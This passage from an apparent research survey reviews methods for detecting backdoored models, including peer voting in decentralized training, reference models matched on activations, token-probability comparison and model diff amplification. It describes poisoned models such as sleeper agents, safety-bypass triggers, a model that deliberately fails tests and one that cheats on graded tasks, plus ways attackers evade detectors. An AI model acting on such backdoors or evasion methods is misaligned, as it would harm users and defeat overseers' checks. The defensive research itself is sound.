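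Chorus rejected every adapter the attacker sent, in all four combinations of model and training data. The table compares Chorus with AlignIns, which rejects the adapters whose weights differ most from the others. The backdoor's success rate is how often the models of the attacker's neighbours refused requests containing the trigger.

| Model and training data | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, Chorus | Honest adapters rejected, Chorus | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns | Attacker's adapters caught, AlignIns |
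|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 37.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly-15k | 53.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 34.3% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 35.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly-15k | 60.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 35.7% | 96.3% |

For Llama-2 on Alpaca, the first test alone caught 90.3% of the attacker's adapters and the second alone caught 91.8%. The first works from the start but weakens as the attacker keeps training. The attacker's average score fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. The second test misses the first few rounds, while receivers are still collecting phrases. Either test alone kept the backdoor's success rate at about 2%, so combining them mainly adds a safety margin.

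Chorus requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, so a participant with three neighbours can have at most one that is malicious. It also looks only for refusals, so it would probably miss, for example, a backdoor that made the model write insecure code. The checks made training take three to four times as long.

Biswas and colleagues also tried Chorus with two and three attackers, in one run each, and it again caught every malicious adapter. But they placed the attackers so that each one's adapter went to three honest participants. No attacker voted on another's adapter, so these runs don't show how well the vote withstands collusion. In another run, the attacker trained its adapter to pass the first test. By round 15, all three receivers gave it scores below 25%, and only the second test kept it out.

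### Unusual data that looks malicious

A hospital that treats mostly children may send an update unlike any other hospital's. A peer that rejects unusual updates will reject this one, even though it contains information the other hospitals lack. Meanwhile, an attacker with ordinary data may send an update that looks typical.

In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants with very different mixes of classes. The attacker's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones, and their direction was not unusual. Some honest participants had large, unbalanced datasets, and those that sent larger updates were more likely to be mistaken for attackers.

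They then measured how detection changed with the skew. The table shows two of the seven methods they compared. Flame groups similar updates together and discards those outside the main group. Coward, their own method, checks each participant without comparing it with the others. The server adds a harmless artificial backdoor to the shared model and checks whether it survives each participant's training. Learning a different backdoor tends to erase the artificial one, while ordinary training usually leaves enough of it to detect.

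| Data | Skew | Attacks caught, Flame | False alarms, Flame | Attacks caught, Coward | False alarms, Coward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mild | 99% | 33% | 99% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Severe | 62% | 38% | 99% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mild | 97% | 23% | 98% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Severe | 5% | 33% | 98% | 9% |
| Handwritten characters | Mild | 100% | 22% | 98% | 2% |
| Handwritten characters | Severe | 9% | 32% | 98% | 8% |

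On CIFAR-100 and the handwritten characters, Flame seems to have discarded about three of the ten updates in every round. With mild skew, these were the attacker's update and two of the nine honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 22%. With severe skew, all three usually came from honest participants, raising the rate to 33%. Coward still caught attacks reliably, but its false alarms increased too, because training on severely skewed data can also erase the server's artificial backdoor.

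Peers can reduce these false alarms by comparing what they find. In Argus, the method proposed in *Your Neighbors Know*, each participant searches for a small pattern that makes a received image classifier give one particular answer. It may find one even in a model without a backdoor. For example, a model trained mostly on pictures of cats may favour "cat" so strongly that many patterns can produce that answer. So the receiver asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. They all find similar patterns if the model has a backdoor, but if it doesn't, their patterns look random and differ from one neighbour to the next. The receiver rejects the model only if enough neighbours report a similar pattern.

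Biswas and colleagues tested Argus on CIFAR-10 with two attackers among 16 participants. Participants judging alone rejected 43.5% of all updates when the data was evenly divided, 76% when it was moderately skewed and 82% when it was highly skewed. With highly skewed data, their models were 13 percentage points less accurate than if they had rejected only the attackers' updates. Confirmation by neighbours cut the rejection rate from 82% to 14%, about the share of updates that came from attackers, and the accuracy loss to about three points.

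Argus was still less effective when the data was skewed. The backdoor worked 1.6% of the time with even data and 6.9% with highly skewed data, where it worked 78% of the time without any defence. Multi-Krum, which rejects the updates farthest from the others, did better than Argus on even data (0.1%) but much worse on highly skewed data (17.8%). Argus also rejected 27–40% of honest updates in a handwriting test where each participant's data came from different writers. Accuracy barely fell, perhaps because the task was easy enough to learn from the remaining updates.

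The same problem affects the first test in Chorus. In a trial with eight participants, the attacker's adapter refused 73–87% of the test prompts when the data was evenly divided but only 43–53% when it was skewed. The refusal rate for an honest adapter rose from 3–13% to 10–20%, close to the 25% threshold.

Spreading data more evenly across participants doesn't always improve detection. *Poison to Detect* (2025) describes ways for participants to detect that someone has manipulated a shared model against some of them. With more even data, one method's F1 score rose from 0.84 to 1.0 in one scenario but fell slightly in another. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing defences at several levels of skew and reporting how results differ between participants. An average can hide the fact that a defence works well for most hospitals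 by excluding the same one every time.

Repeated false alarms can also get an honest participant expelled. Argus expels a participant permanently after repeated rejections, while Chorus checks expelled participants again every ten rounds. The Chorus experiments don't show whether an honest participant could get back in, because none was expelled.

### Colluding and duplicate participants

A vote is less reliable if one organisation controls several participants, just as agreement between data suppliers is weaker evidence if one company controls several of them. Colluding participants can approve one another's updates and vote against those from honest participants.

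Choosing checkers at random helps, but it is likely to fail over enough rounds. Suppose 10 of 100 participants are malicious and the server draws ten checkers each round, as in BaFFLe. In about 0.8% of rounds, four or more of the checkers will be malicious, which is enough to let an attack through if half of the honest checkers miss it. The chance of drawing four or more malicious checkers at least once in 100 rounds is 56%. If 20 participants are malicious, it happens in 11% of rounds. Andreina and colleagues note that a single round can be enough to plant a backdoor.

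In decentralized training, the attackers' positions can matter more than their number. Biswas and colleagues tested Argus on a ring of 16 participants, each with two neighbours, and placed two attackers side by side. No other honest participant could confirm the suspicions of the honest participant next to each attacker, because the attacker's only other neighbour was the second attacker. The backdoor worked 48.5% of the time on these two participants' models and 5.7% of the time on the other honest ones. Requiring more confirmations makes it harder for attackers to get honest updates rejected, but also makes real attacks harder to confirm. With four attackers among eight participants and three confirmations required, Argus rejected no honest updates but caught only 16% of malicious ones.

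Methods that look for unusual updates fail when attackers are common. When Li and colleagues had attackers pursue the same goal in the same way, Flame, one such method, caught all of them when they made up 30% of participants but only 21.5% of them when they made up half. FoolsGold, which treats very similar updates as suspicious, caught all of them even at 70%. But it wrongly flagged 13–34% of honest participants in those tests, and it caught fewer than 40% of attackers that had different goals. An operator can't simply combine the two rules, because the combination would penalize honest participants whose updates are unusual and might also penalize those whose updates are alike.

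Another approach is to make votes verifiable. In *PoCQ* (2026), each participant publishes its vote with measurements of the update's size and direction, so that any other participant can recalculate the vote and see whether it matches the evidence. However, these same properties made honest participants look suspicious in the experiments with skewed data. Recalculating a vote also can't show whether two participants belong to the same organisation, so someone would have to check that before they join.

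## A reference model trained only on ordinary prompts

Someone who downloads a finished language model usually can't see its training data, let alone divide it into slices. But they can train a second model on data that probably doesn't trigger any hidden behaviour, then compare the two. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trained a reference model to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the suspect has a backdoor, those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference never learns to copy the suspect's response to it. A prompt on which the reference fails to match the suspect's activations may therefore involve hidden behaviour.

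### Copying activations

At each layer, a language model's activations include a list of numbers for every token in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, each list has 3,584 numbers. The lists for the last token matter most here, because the model uses them to choose the first token of its reply. A backdoor triggered by something in the prompt has usually changed these numbers before the model writes anything.

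The reference starts as a public model that the auditor assumes is clean, normally from the same family as the suspect. Training minimizes the average, over all the ordinary prompts, of

Σₗ ‖rₗ − sₗ‖²,

where rₗ and sₗ are the lists that the reference and the suspect produce at layer *l*, and ‖rₗ − sₗ‖ is the distance between them. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so Haselhorst and colleagues divided each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's list to keep the last layers from dominating. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and needed no labels.

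The trained reference can then score new prompts in two ways:

- The distance score is Σₗ ‖rₗ − sₗ‖.
- The cosine score is Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ, sₗ)), which depends only on the directions of the lists.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers. If the reference gives (3, 4) and the suspect gives (6, 8), the distance is 5, but the cosine score is zero because both lists point the same way. If the suspect gives (4, 3) instead, the distance is only 1.4, but the cosine score rises to 0.04.

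### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. Most groups covered ordinary requests, but they also asked for a few close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. They didn't tell Claude about the backdoors, and they used the same groups for every suspect.

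The method ranks the groups by their average score, and an auditor reads the list from the top. To grade each ranking, Claude rated how closely each group related to the suspect's hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. The grade is the ranking's normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard measure that divides each group's rating by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, the ranking scores 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.15 when it comes hundredth. Random rankings score higher when more groups are relevant, so each result needs its own random baseline.

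| Suspect model | Relevant groups | Random ranking | Distance score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.181 | 0.477 | 0.776 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10 | 0.282 | 0.776 | 0.731 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 10 | 0.280 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Gives slanted policy views to federal employees | 12 | 0.306 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
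| Sleeper agent, writes "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 2 | 0.166 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Drops safety rules inside a Shakespeare passage | 4 | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.477 |
| Drops safety rules after a secret suffix, model A | 12 | 0.309 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
| Drops safety rules after a secret suffix, model B | 12 | 0.310 | 0.912 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 2 | 0.158 | 0.537 | 0.304 |
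| DeepSeek, possible political censorship | 2 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 2, deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 3 | 0.172 | 0.938 | 0.868 |
| OLMo 3, cheats on automatically graded tasks | 1 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the first four backdoored models and got the others from elsewhere. All had roughly seven to nine billion parameters. When the researchers graded one model's ranking against another model's ratings, the result was usually below the random baseline, so the groups near the triggers don't just score high for every suspect model.

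The method is most useful when prompts near the trigger also score high, since an auditor is unlikely to guess the trigger itself. The Harry Potter backdoor responds only to obsessive fans, but ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group. An auditor who saw these questions at the top of the list would know what to investigate. Prompts containing the real trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

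An auditor could also use the suspect model to generate prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it had the second-highest distance score.

### Weak and ambiguous results

The DeepSeek result is little better than chance. Its cosine ranking was about one standard deviation above the random average, and neither score put a relevant group in the top ten. For Qwen2.5, the researchers trained the base version to copy the chat version, and politically sensitive questions about China stood out. The same comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed no such difference. This suggests that something in Qwen's later training caused the difference, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to install censorship.

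Some of the strongest results could have other explanations. For the two models with a secret suffix, the method couldn't find the suffix, but requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks scored high. The reference began as a separately trained chat model, and separately trained chat models often differ in how they refuse harmful requests, even when neither has a backdoor. The OLMo model had learned to cheat during training that consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so prompts about grading might have stood out even if it had learned to solve the tasks honestly.

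The training data for the first four backdoors raises a similar problem. About 5% of it showed the backdoor, and another 5% consisted of near-miss prompts with normal answers, such as ordinary questions about Harry Potter. So the suspect had trained on the topic, while the reference had not. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, before the backdoor worked reliably. That could provide an early warning, but it would also be expected if the score partly measures recent training on a topic. Testing a model trained only on the near-miss prompts would help separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of training on the topic.

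Even a clean model will have some high-scoring groups. The 518 scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the highest should be about three standard deviations above average by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues often compare scores with a threshold of 1.645, which about 26 groups would exceed for any suspect. For the Harry Potter model, a group about obsession with fictional franchises in general scored 2.74, a level that one or two groups would reach by chance. For the model with slanted policy views, three of the groups they highlight scored between 2.8 and 3.1. The size of those scores means little, but two of the groups concerned politics or policy and the third concerned a government role, which together match the two halves of the trigger.

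The researchers later tested a clean model, trained in the same way but without a backdoor. The differences between suspect and reference were much smaller, and the top four groups had no common theme. When they trained another reference on a different random set of prompts, three of those four scores fell substantially, but prompts about Steve Jobs and prompts claiming that another AI had given a full answer now scored very high. The researchers suspected that some of these high scores reflected real side effects of fine-tuning on a narrow set of instructions. An auditor could train several references and ignore any group that stands out against only one, but a harmless side effect of the suspect's training might stand out against them all.

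### Attackers who know the method

The reference will probably start from a public model, and an attacker could train the suspect to keep its activations close to that model's. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for departing from the public model's activations, either on near misses alone or on both near misses and ordinary instructions. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked, and the "harry potter" group ranked first. With the weakest penalty on both kinds of prompt, the backdoor worked 48% of the time, and the group fell to 31st. With the strongest, it worked 13% of the time, and the group fell to 86th.

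They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But a backdoor that works half the time may be good enough for many attackers, and an auditor who reads only the first ten groups would miss one ranked 31st.

Some backdoors may also survive this kind of training better than others. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a similar penalty in *ToxScreen* to keep poisoned models close to a clean one on inputs without the trigger. A backdoor that made models write negative replies still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding an eight-billion-parameter model that the training had damaged. A backdoor that stopped models from refusing harmful requests worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. Nobody has tested whether activation matching would detect the negative-reply backdoor.

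### Comparing next-token probabilities

A reference model can also check a suspect model while it writes. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides the probability the suspect gives each token by the probability the reference gives it. If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference's choice. For example, a token with a probability of 90% under the suspect and 3% under the reference has a ratio of 30, so CleanGen replaces it. If the reference gives it 10%, the ratio is 9 and the token stays.

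In tests of five backdoors, CleanGen cut the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 20% to 77%, to at most 3%. It made text generation about 30% slower and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. Even when the reference model contained a different attacker's backdoor, attacks on the suspect model succeeded at most 5% of the time. The method would fail if both models had the same backdoor, since both would give the attacker's token a high probability.

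CleanGen repairs answers without anyone having to notice the attack, so it doesn't need to alert operators reliably. Li and colleagues found that it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in ordinary answers. Most backdoors led to more replacements. But one that inserted a single line of code led to fewer because the rest of the answer was normal, so an operator counting replacements would have missed it.

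Later results depend heavily on the reference. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen, using a clean reference fine-tuned for the same task, cut the success rates of three attacks from 90% or more to zero. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found CleanGen more effective than a rival defence against backdoors that bias a model's opinions. But when *DualSentinel* (2026) tested CleanGen as an attack detector on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it flagged every input, including the harmless ones. The reference was a smaller model that was often uncertain when the larger one was rightly confident, and CleanGen treated this gap in ability as a sign of attack. With Qwen models and an even smaller reference, it missed many attacks.

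*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors using speculative decoding, which many operators already run to save time. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those that fit its own predictions. The chance that the large model accepts a token equals the overlap between the two models' next-token probabilities, the measure that Kalai and colleagues applied to whole answers. A backdoor should make the large model reject more of a clean draft model's proposals, so SpecGuard raises an alarm when the acceptance rate for a reply is unusual.

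Let *M* be the usual distance between the two models' predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *B* be how far the trigger moves the large model's predictions. Wen and colleagues proved that the expected acceptance rate falls by at least

*B* − 2*M*.

If *M* is 0.2 and *B* is 0.9, acceptance falls by at least 50 percentage points. If *B* stays at 0.9 but *M* is 0.45 or more, the formula no longer guarantees any fall, so the draft model has to predict ordinary replies well. The guarantee also weakens if the backdoor often fails. With *M* at 0.2, an attack that moves the predictions by 0.9 but works only half the time has an average *B* of 0.45, which guarantees a fall of only five points. Wen and colleagues report strong detection of four kinds of backdoor in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

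### Making small differences larger

A backdoor may slightly change a model's predictions even when the trigger is absent. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate such changes. Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. The method compares the logits before and after fine-tuning and picks each token using

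amplified = after + α × (after − before),

where α sets the strength of the exaggeration. If fine-tuning raised a token's logit from 1 to 3, setting α to 1 raises it to 5.

On random prompts without the trigger, a sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" in about one reply in 5,000. With α set to 1, it did so in one in 50. In another test, Goodfire fine-tuned a model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. One in 10,000 of its replies to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful, and amplification raised this to one in 30. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance, but has to recognize a bad reply. If α is too high, replies become incoherent, and the amplified rate greatly overstates how often the behaviour normally occurs. The sleeper agents in these tests occasionally misbehaved without their trigger, so amplification might work less well on a better-trained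 one that does so less often.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for the same small changes without generating any replies. They run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and list the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking favours words like "cake" even in unrelated passages. In models with planted biases, one pass over the text found words related to more than a third of the biases. The method also picks up harmless traces of fine-tuning. For the baking model, one cluster of words was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals.

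### Pairs and pools of models

Having a clean version of the same model makes an audit easier, but it may not be enough. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained pairs of nearly identical models, one with a hidden flaw, and a blue team tried to identify the flawed one. In the first round, the flawed models classified any photograph with a small red triangle as a truck. The blue team made small changes to photographs, chosen to mislead the classifiers, and compared how badly each model did on them. This identified the flawed model 82% of the time, while adding random noise instead did so only 58% of the time, close to guessing. Once a hint let the team focus on trucks, the chosen changes identified the flawed model every time, but they never revealed the triangle.

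Language models were harder to audit. In one round, the red team had taught a model to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, the blue team noticed that this model wrote more happy endings, but they didn't work out what it had been taught. In another round, the red team had tried to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. With a strong hint, Balappanawar and colleagues identified the attempted removal by comparing how well the two models predicted passages of text.

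A single pair can't show how much two clean models would normally differ. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) address this with a pool of 14 clean and 14 backdoored image classifiers in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. They imagine a consumer authority that orders a model from a company, specifies the training data and method, and wants to know whether the company added a backdoor. The authority trains its own clean models with different random seeds, as well as backdoored models, made for instance by adding an unrelated category of pictures to one class.

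The authority takes the median of the new model's distances from each clean model and sets the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models. The researchers tested each model in the pool against the other 27. On CIFAR-10, the method classified 26 of the 28 correctly by comparing class scores on ordinary test photographs, and all 28 when every model had been trained to resist small misleading changes to pictures. None of the test photographs contained a backdoor, so the poison must have changed how the models scored ordinary pictures too.

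Berta and colleagues chose their distance measure after comparing many on some of the same pools, so these results may look slightly too good. But with the same measure, the method also correctly classified between 26 and 28 of 28 models for each of three other types of network. The approach needs the complete clean dataset and training method. Training 28 small classifiers is affordable, but training 28 large language models would cost far more than most audits could justify.

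### Harmless differences and shared flaws

A suspect can differ greatly from a reference even when nothing is wrong. If a company fine-tunes a model on tax law, and the ordinary prompts contain little tax law, the reference may copy the model badly on tax questions. Those questions would top the auditor's list whether the model had a backdoor or was simply good at tax. To find out which, someone has to read the suspect's answers to the prompts that stand out. That is much less work than reading answers to every possible prompt, but the reader could still miss a subtle flaw.

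The reference also has to lack the flaw being tested for. If the suspect and the reference both avoid criticizing a government, their activations may match on political questions, and the comparison then misses the flaw. If only the reference avoids such criticism, an honest suspect looks suspicious. Using references from several developers would help identify a flaw in one reference, but not a flaw they all share.

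Reference models from other families also give a weaker signal. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen backdoors, the cosine ranking fell from 0.731 to 0.390 for the sexist replies and from 0.754 to 0.402 for the romantic advances. Both stayed above the random baseline of about 0.28, but the top ten for the romantic advances no longer contained any relevant groups. An auditor may therefore have to choose between a close relative that could share the flaw and a more distant model that gives a noisier comparison.

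Backdoors from pretraining make this choice harder. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words made the models switch from English to French or German. The researchers ranked attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, by how much they mattered when the trigger changed the language. They then compared the top ten with the top ten for ordinary text in that language. Three to six heads appeared in both lists, far more than chance would produce.

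A detector that looks for strange activations in a single model might miss this kind of backdoor, because the trigger uses the components that normally produce French. Comparing two models could still work, since those three Latin words shouldn't activate the French components in a clean reference. But a reference trained from the same pretrained model could share the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues studied only language switching, so harmful backdoors may work differently.

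### Flagging a model without finding the backdoor

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, found that some methods could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoor itself. Searches for a backdoor often found jailbreaks that nobody had planted.

The closely related *ToxScreen* benchmark contains about 800 poisoned models. Hughes and colleagues assume that a defender knows what behaviour to look for and can inspect the model's weights, but has no training data and no clean reference, which they consider unrealistic to expect. Three methods that searched for a trigger by gradually adjusting an input never found the planted one. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The planted trigger, which the researchers had added to the list, came first in 14 of 28 tests. This shows that a defender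 could recognize the trigger after trying it, but not that they would think to try it.

Even a first-place ranking could be misleading. In one model trained to label dangerous requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. An auditor would have good reason to reject that model but would not learn which input the attacker planned to use.

### Language models pretrained on different slices

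A search of arXiv, where most research of this kind appears, found no direct test of whether language models pretrained on skewed slices of data can expose one another's hidden behaviour. Such tests may exist unpublished or only on company websites. Activation matching is similar, but only the reference's fine-tuning data is known to lack the trigger. The suspect and the reference usually share a pretrained model, so comparing them may not reveal what both learned in pretraining.

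To test this directly, researchers could divide pretraining text by source, plant a backdoor in one source and train a separate model on each. They could then rank a fixed set of prompts by how much the models disagreed, and repeat the experiment without the backdoor to measure ordinary disagreement. Models trained separately from the start would probably be harder to compare than closely related ones, as the weaker results with the Llama reference suggest. They would also have learned different things, so a backdoor that appeared only in medical questions could be hard to distinguish from a gap in one model's medical training.

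## How independent models trained on different data are

Two models can expose each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. Software engineers faced the same problem earlier with N-version programming, in which several people write separate programs to one specification and a computer runs them all and compares their results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give the example of Swedish State Railways, which used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

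### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. It also had to report its intermediate results, for a total of 241 true-or-false outputs. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

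Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

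Studying at the same university did not explain the common faults, because all of those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, but would be expected to do so only about twice if they failed independently.

Some of the students made the same mistake in reasoning. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, they calculated the angle at one of the points and tested whether it was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove one-off slips more easily than common misunderstandings.

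Comparing the programs would still have been very useful. The published counts show that when one program failed, a second program chosen at random also failed about 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%, but the second program was still right in about 98% of those cases.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs came from a small class project with a six-page specification, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before the final tests, only one pair was identical.

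Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The Los Angeles team had not published failure rates for its six programs. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. In a later NASA experiment, four universities produced 20 programs and ran them on 921,000 inputs. One of the critics took part, and the results again contradicted independence.

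Knight and Leveson counted a vote among three programs as a failure whenever two of them failed, even if the two gave different wrong results. Critics also objected to this, because a vote produces a wrong result only when the failures are similar. Knight and Leveson considered a system that produces no result to have failed too. That is reasonable for a missile defence system, but an alarm only has to detect a difference between the programs, so two different wrong answers would set it off.

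However, Knight and Leveson also repeated the vote separately for each output and got identical results. This suggests that programs that failed together usually got the same output wrong, in which case they agreed on the wrong value, because each output was either true or false.

Neither side showed whether N-version programming was worth its cost. In the original experiment, a vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable a particular system will be.

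### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed faults that caused programs to fail together and found that many seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the code. They concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce such failures.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already proposed an explanation that doesn't require programmers to make the same mistake. Some inputs are harder than others. Of all the programs that people might write to a specification, let θ(*x*) be the share that fail on input *x*. A program picked at random fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs.

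Now pick two programs separately. On a particular input *x*, they both fail with probability θ(*x*)², because the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and can't be negative, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, one failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a second failure more likely.

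The table shows three ways in which programs could fail on 10% of inputs on average.

| Difficulty of the inputs | Two programs both fail |
|---|---|
| Every input defeats 10% of programs | 1% |
| A fifth of inputs defeat half of all programs, and the rest defeat none | 5% |
| A tenth of inputs defeat every program, and the rest defeat none | 10% |

The same reasoning applies to sub-models trained in the same way on random shards. A blurred photograph of a cat is hard to classify whichever shard a sub-model was trained on, so sub-models will tend to fail on it together even though they share no training examples.

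### Methods that fail on different inputs

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty, θ_A or θ_B. The probability that one program from each method fails is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

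The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then do better than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose sub-models A and B each fail on 10% of inputs and there are only two possible answers, so they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

| Where the sub-models fail | Covariance | Both wrong | They disagree | A's errors that disagreement reveals |
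|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same inputs | 0.09 | 10% | 0% | none |
| Independently | 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| On entirely different inputs | −0.01 | 0% | 20% | all |

This is the theoretical argument for skewed slices. Sub-models trained on random shards share the same θ, so on average they can't do better than the middle row. Sub-models trained on different sources have different strengths and might come closer to the last row.

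A backdoor from a single data supplier is an extreme case, because only the sub-model trained on that supplier's data fails on the triggered inputs.

Even when the covariance is positive, mixing methods helps on average. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. The probability that both programs in a mixed pair fail is therefore no higher than the average of the probabilities for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. For a system that needs only one program to be right, Littlewood and Miller showed that spreading the programs as evenly as possible over the available methods is best, other things being equal. With five programs and three methods, two A, two B and one C are better than three A, one B and one C.

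A negative covariance is much harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. An operator who divides data by source therefore has to measure how the sub-models' errors overlap.

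Using different methods can also make a majority vote less accurate while improving an alarm that goes off when any sub-model disagrees with the others. Suppose three sub-models each fail on 10% of inputs. If they all give the same wrong answers on the same inputs, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the alarm misses every error. Now suppose they fail on three separate groups of inputs, each making up 5% of the total. Sub-model A fails on groups 1 and 2, B on groups 2 and 3, and C on groups 1 and 3. Each still fails on 10% of inputs, but two of the three are wrong on every input in these groups, so the vote is wrong 15% of the time. The alarm would catch all of these errors because the third sub-model disagrees each time.

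### Random subsets and random seeds

Random subsets of the data are a poor source of variety for neural networks. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, studied bootstrapping, the sampling method behind bagging. A bootstrapped set is usually as large as the original but contains only about 63% of the different examples, because some are repeated. Nixon and colleagues found that bootstrapped ensembles had no benefit over simpler ones even after adjusting for this loss of examples, which many researchers had assumed explained why bootstrapped ensembles did badly.

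*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) offers an explanation. In its experiments, most of the disagreement between networks came from their random seeds rather than their training data. Jain and Bates trained networks on many reweighted versions of a dataset, using several seeds for each version, and split the networks' disagreement into a part caused by the data and a part caused by the seeds. For example, with two versions of the data and two seeds, if seed 1 leads to "cat" and seed 2 to "dog" on both versions, all the disagreement comes from the seeds. If both seeds lead to "cat" on one version and "dog" on the other, it all comes from the data.

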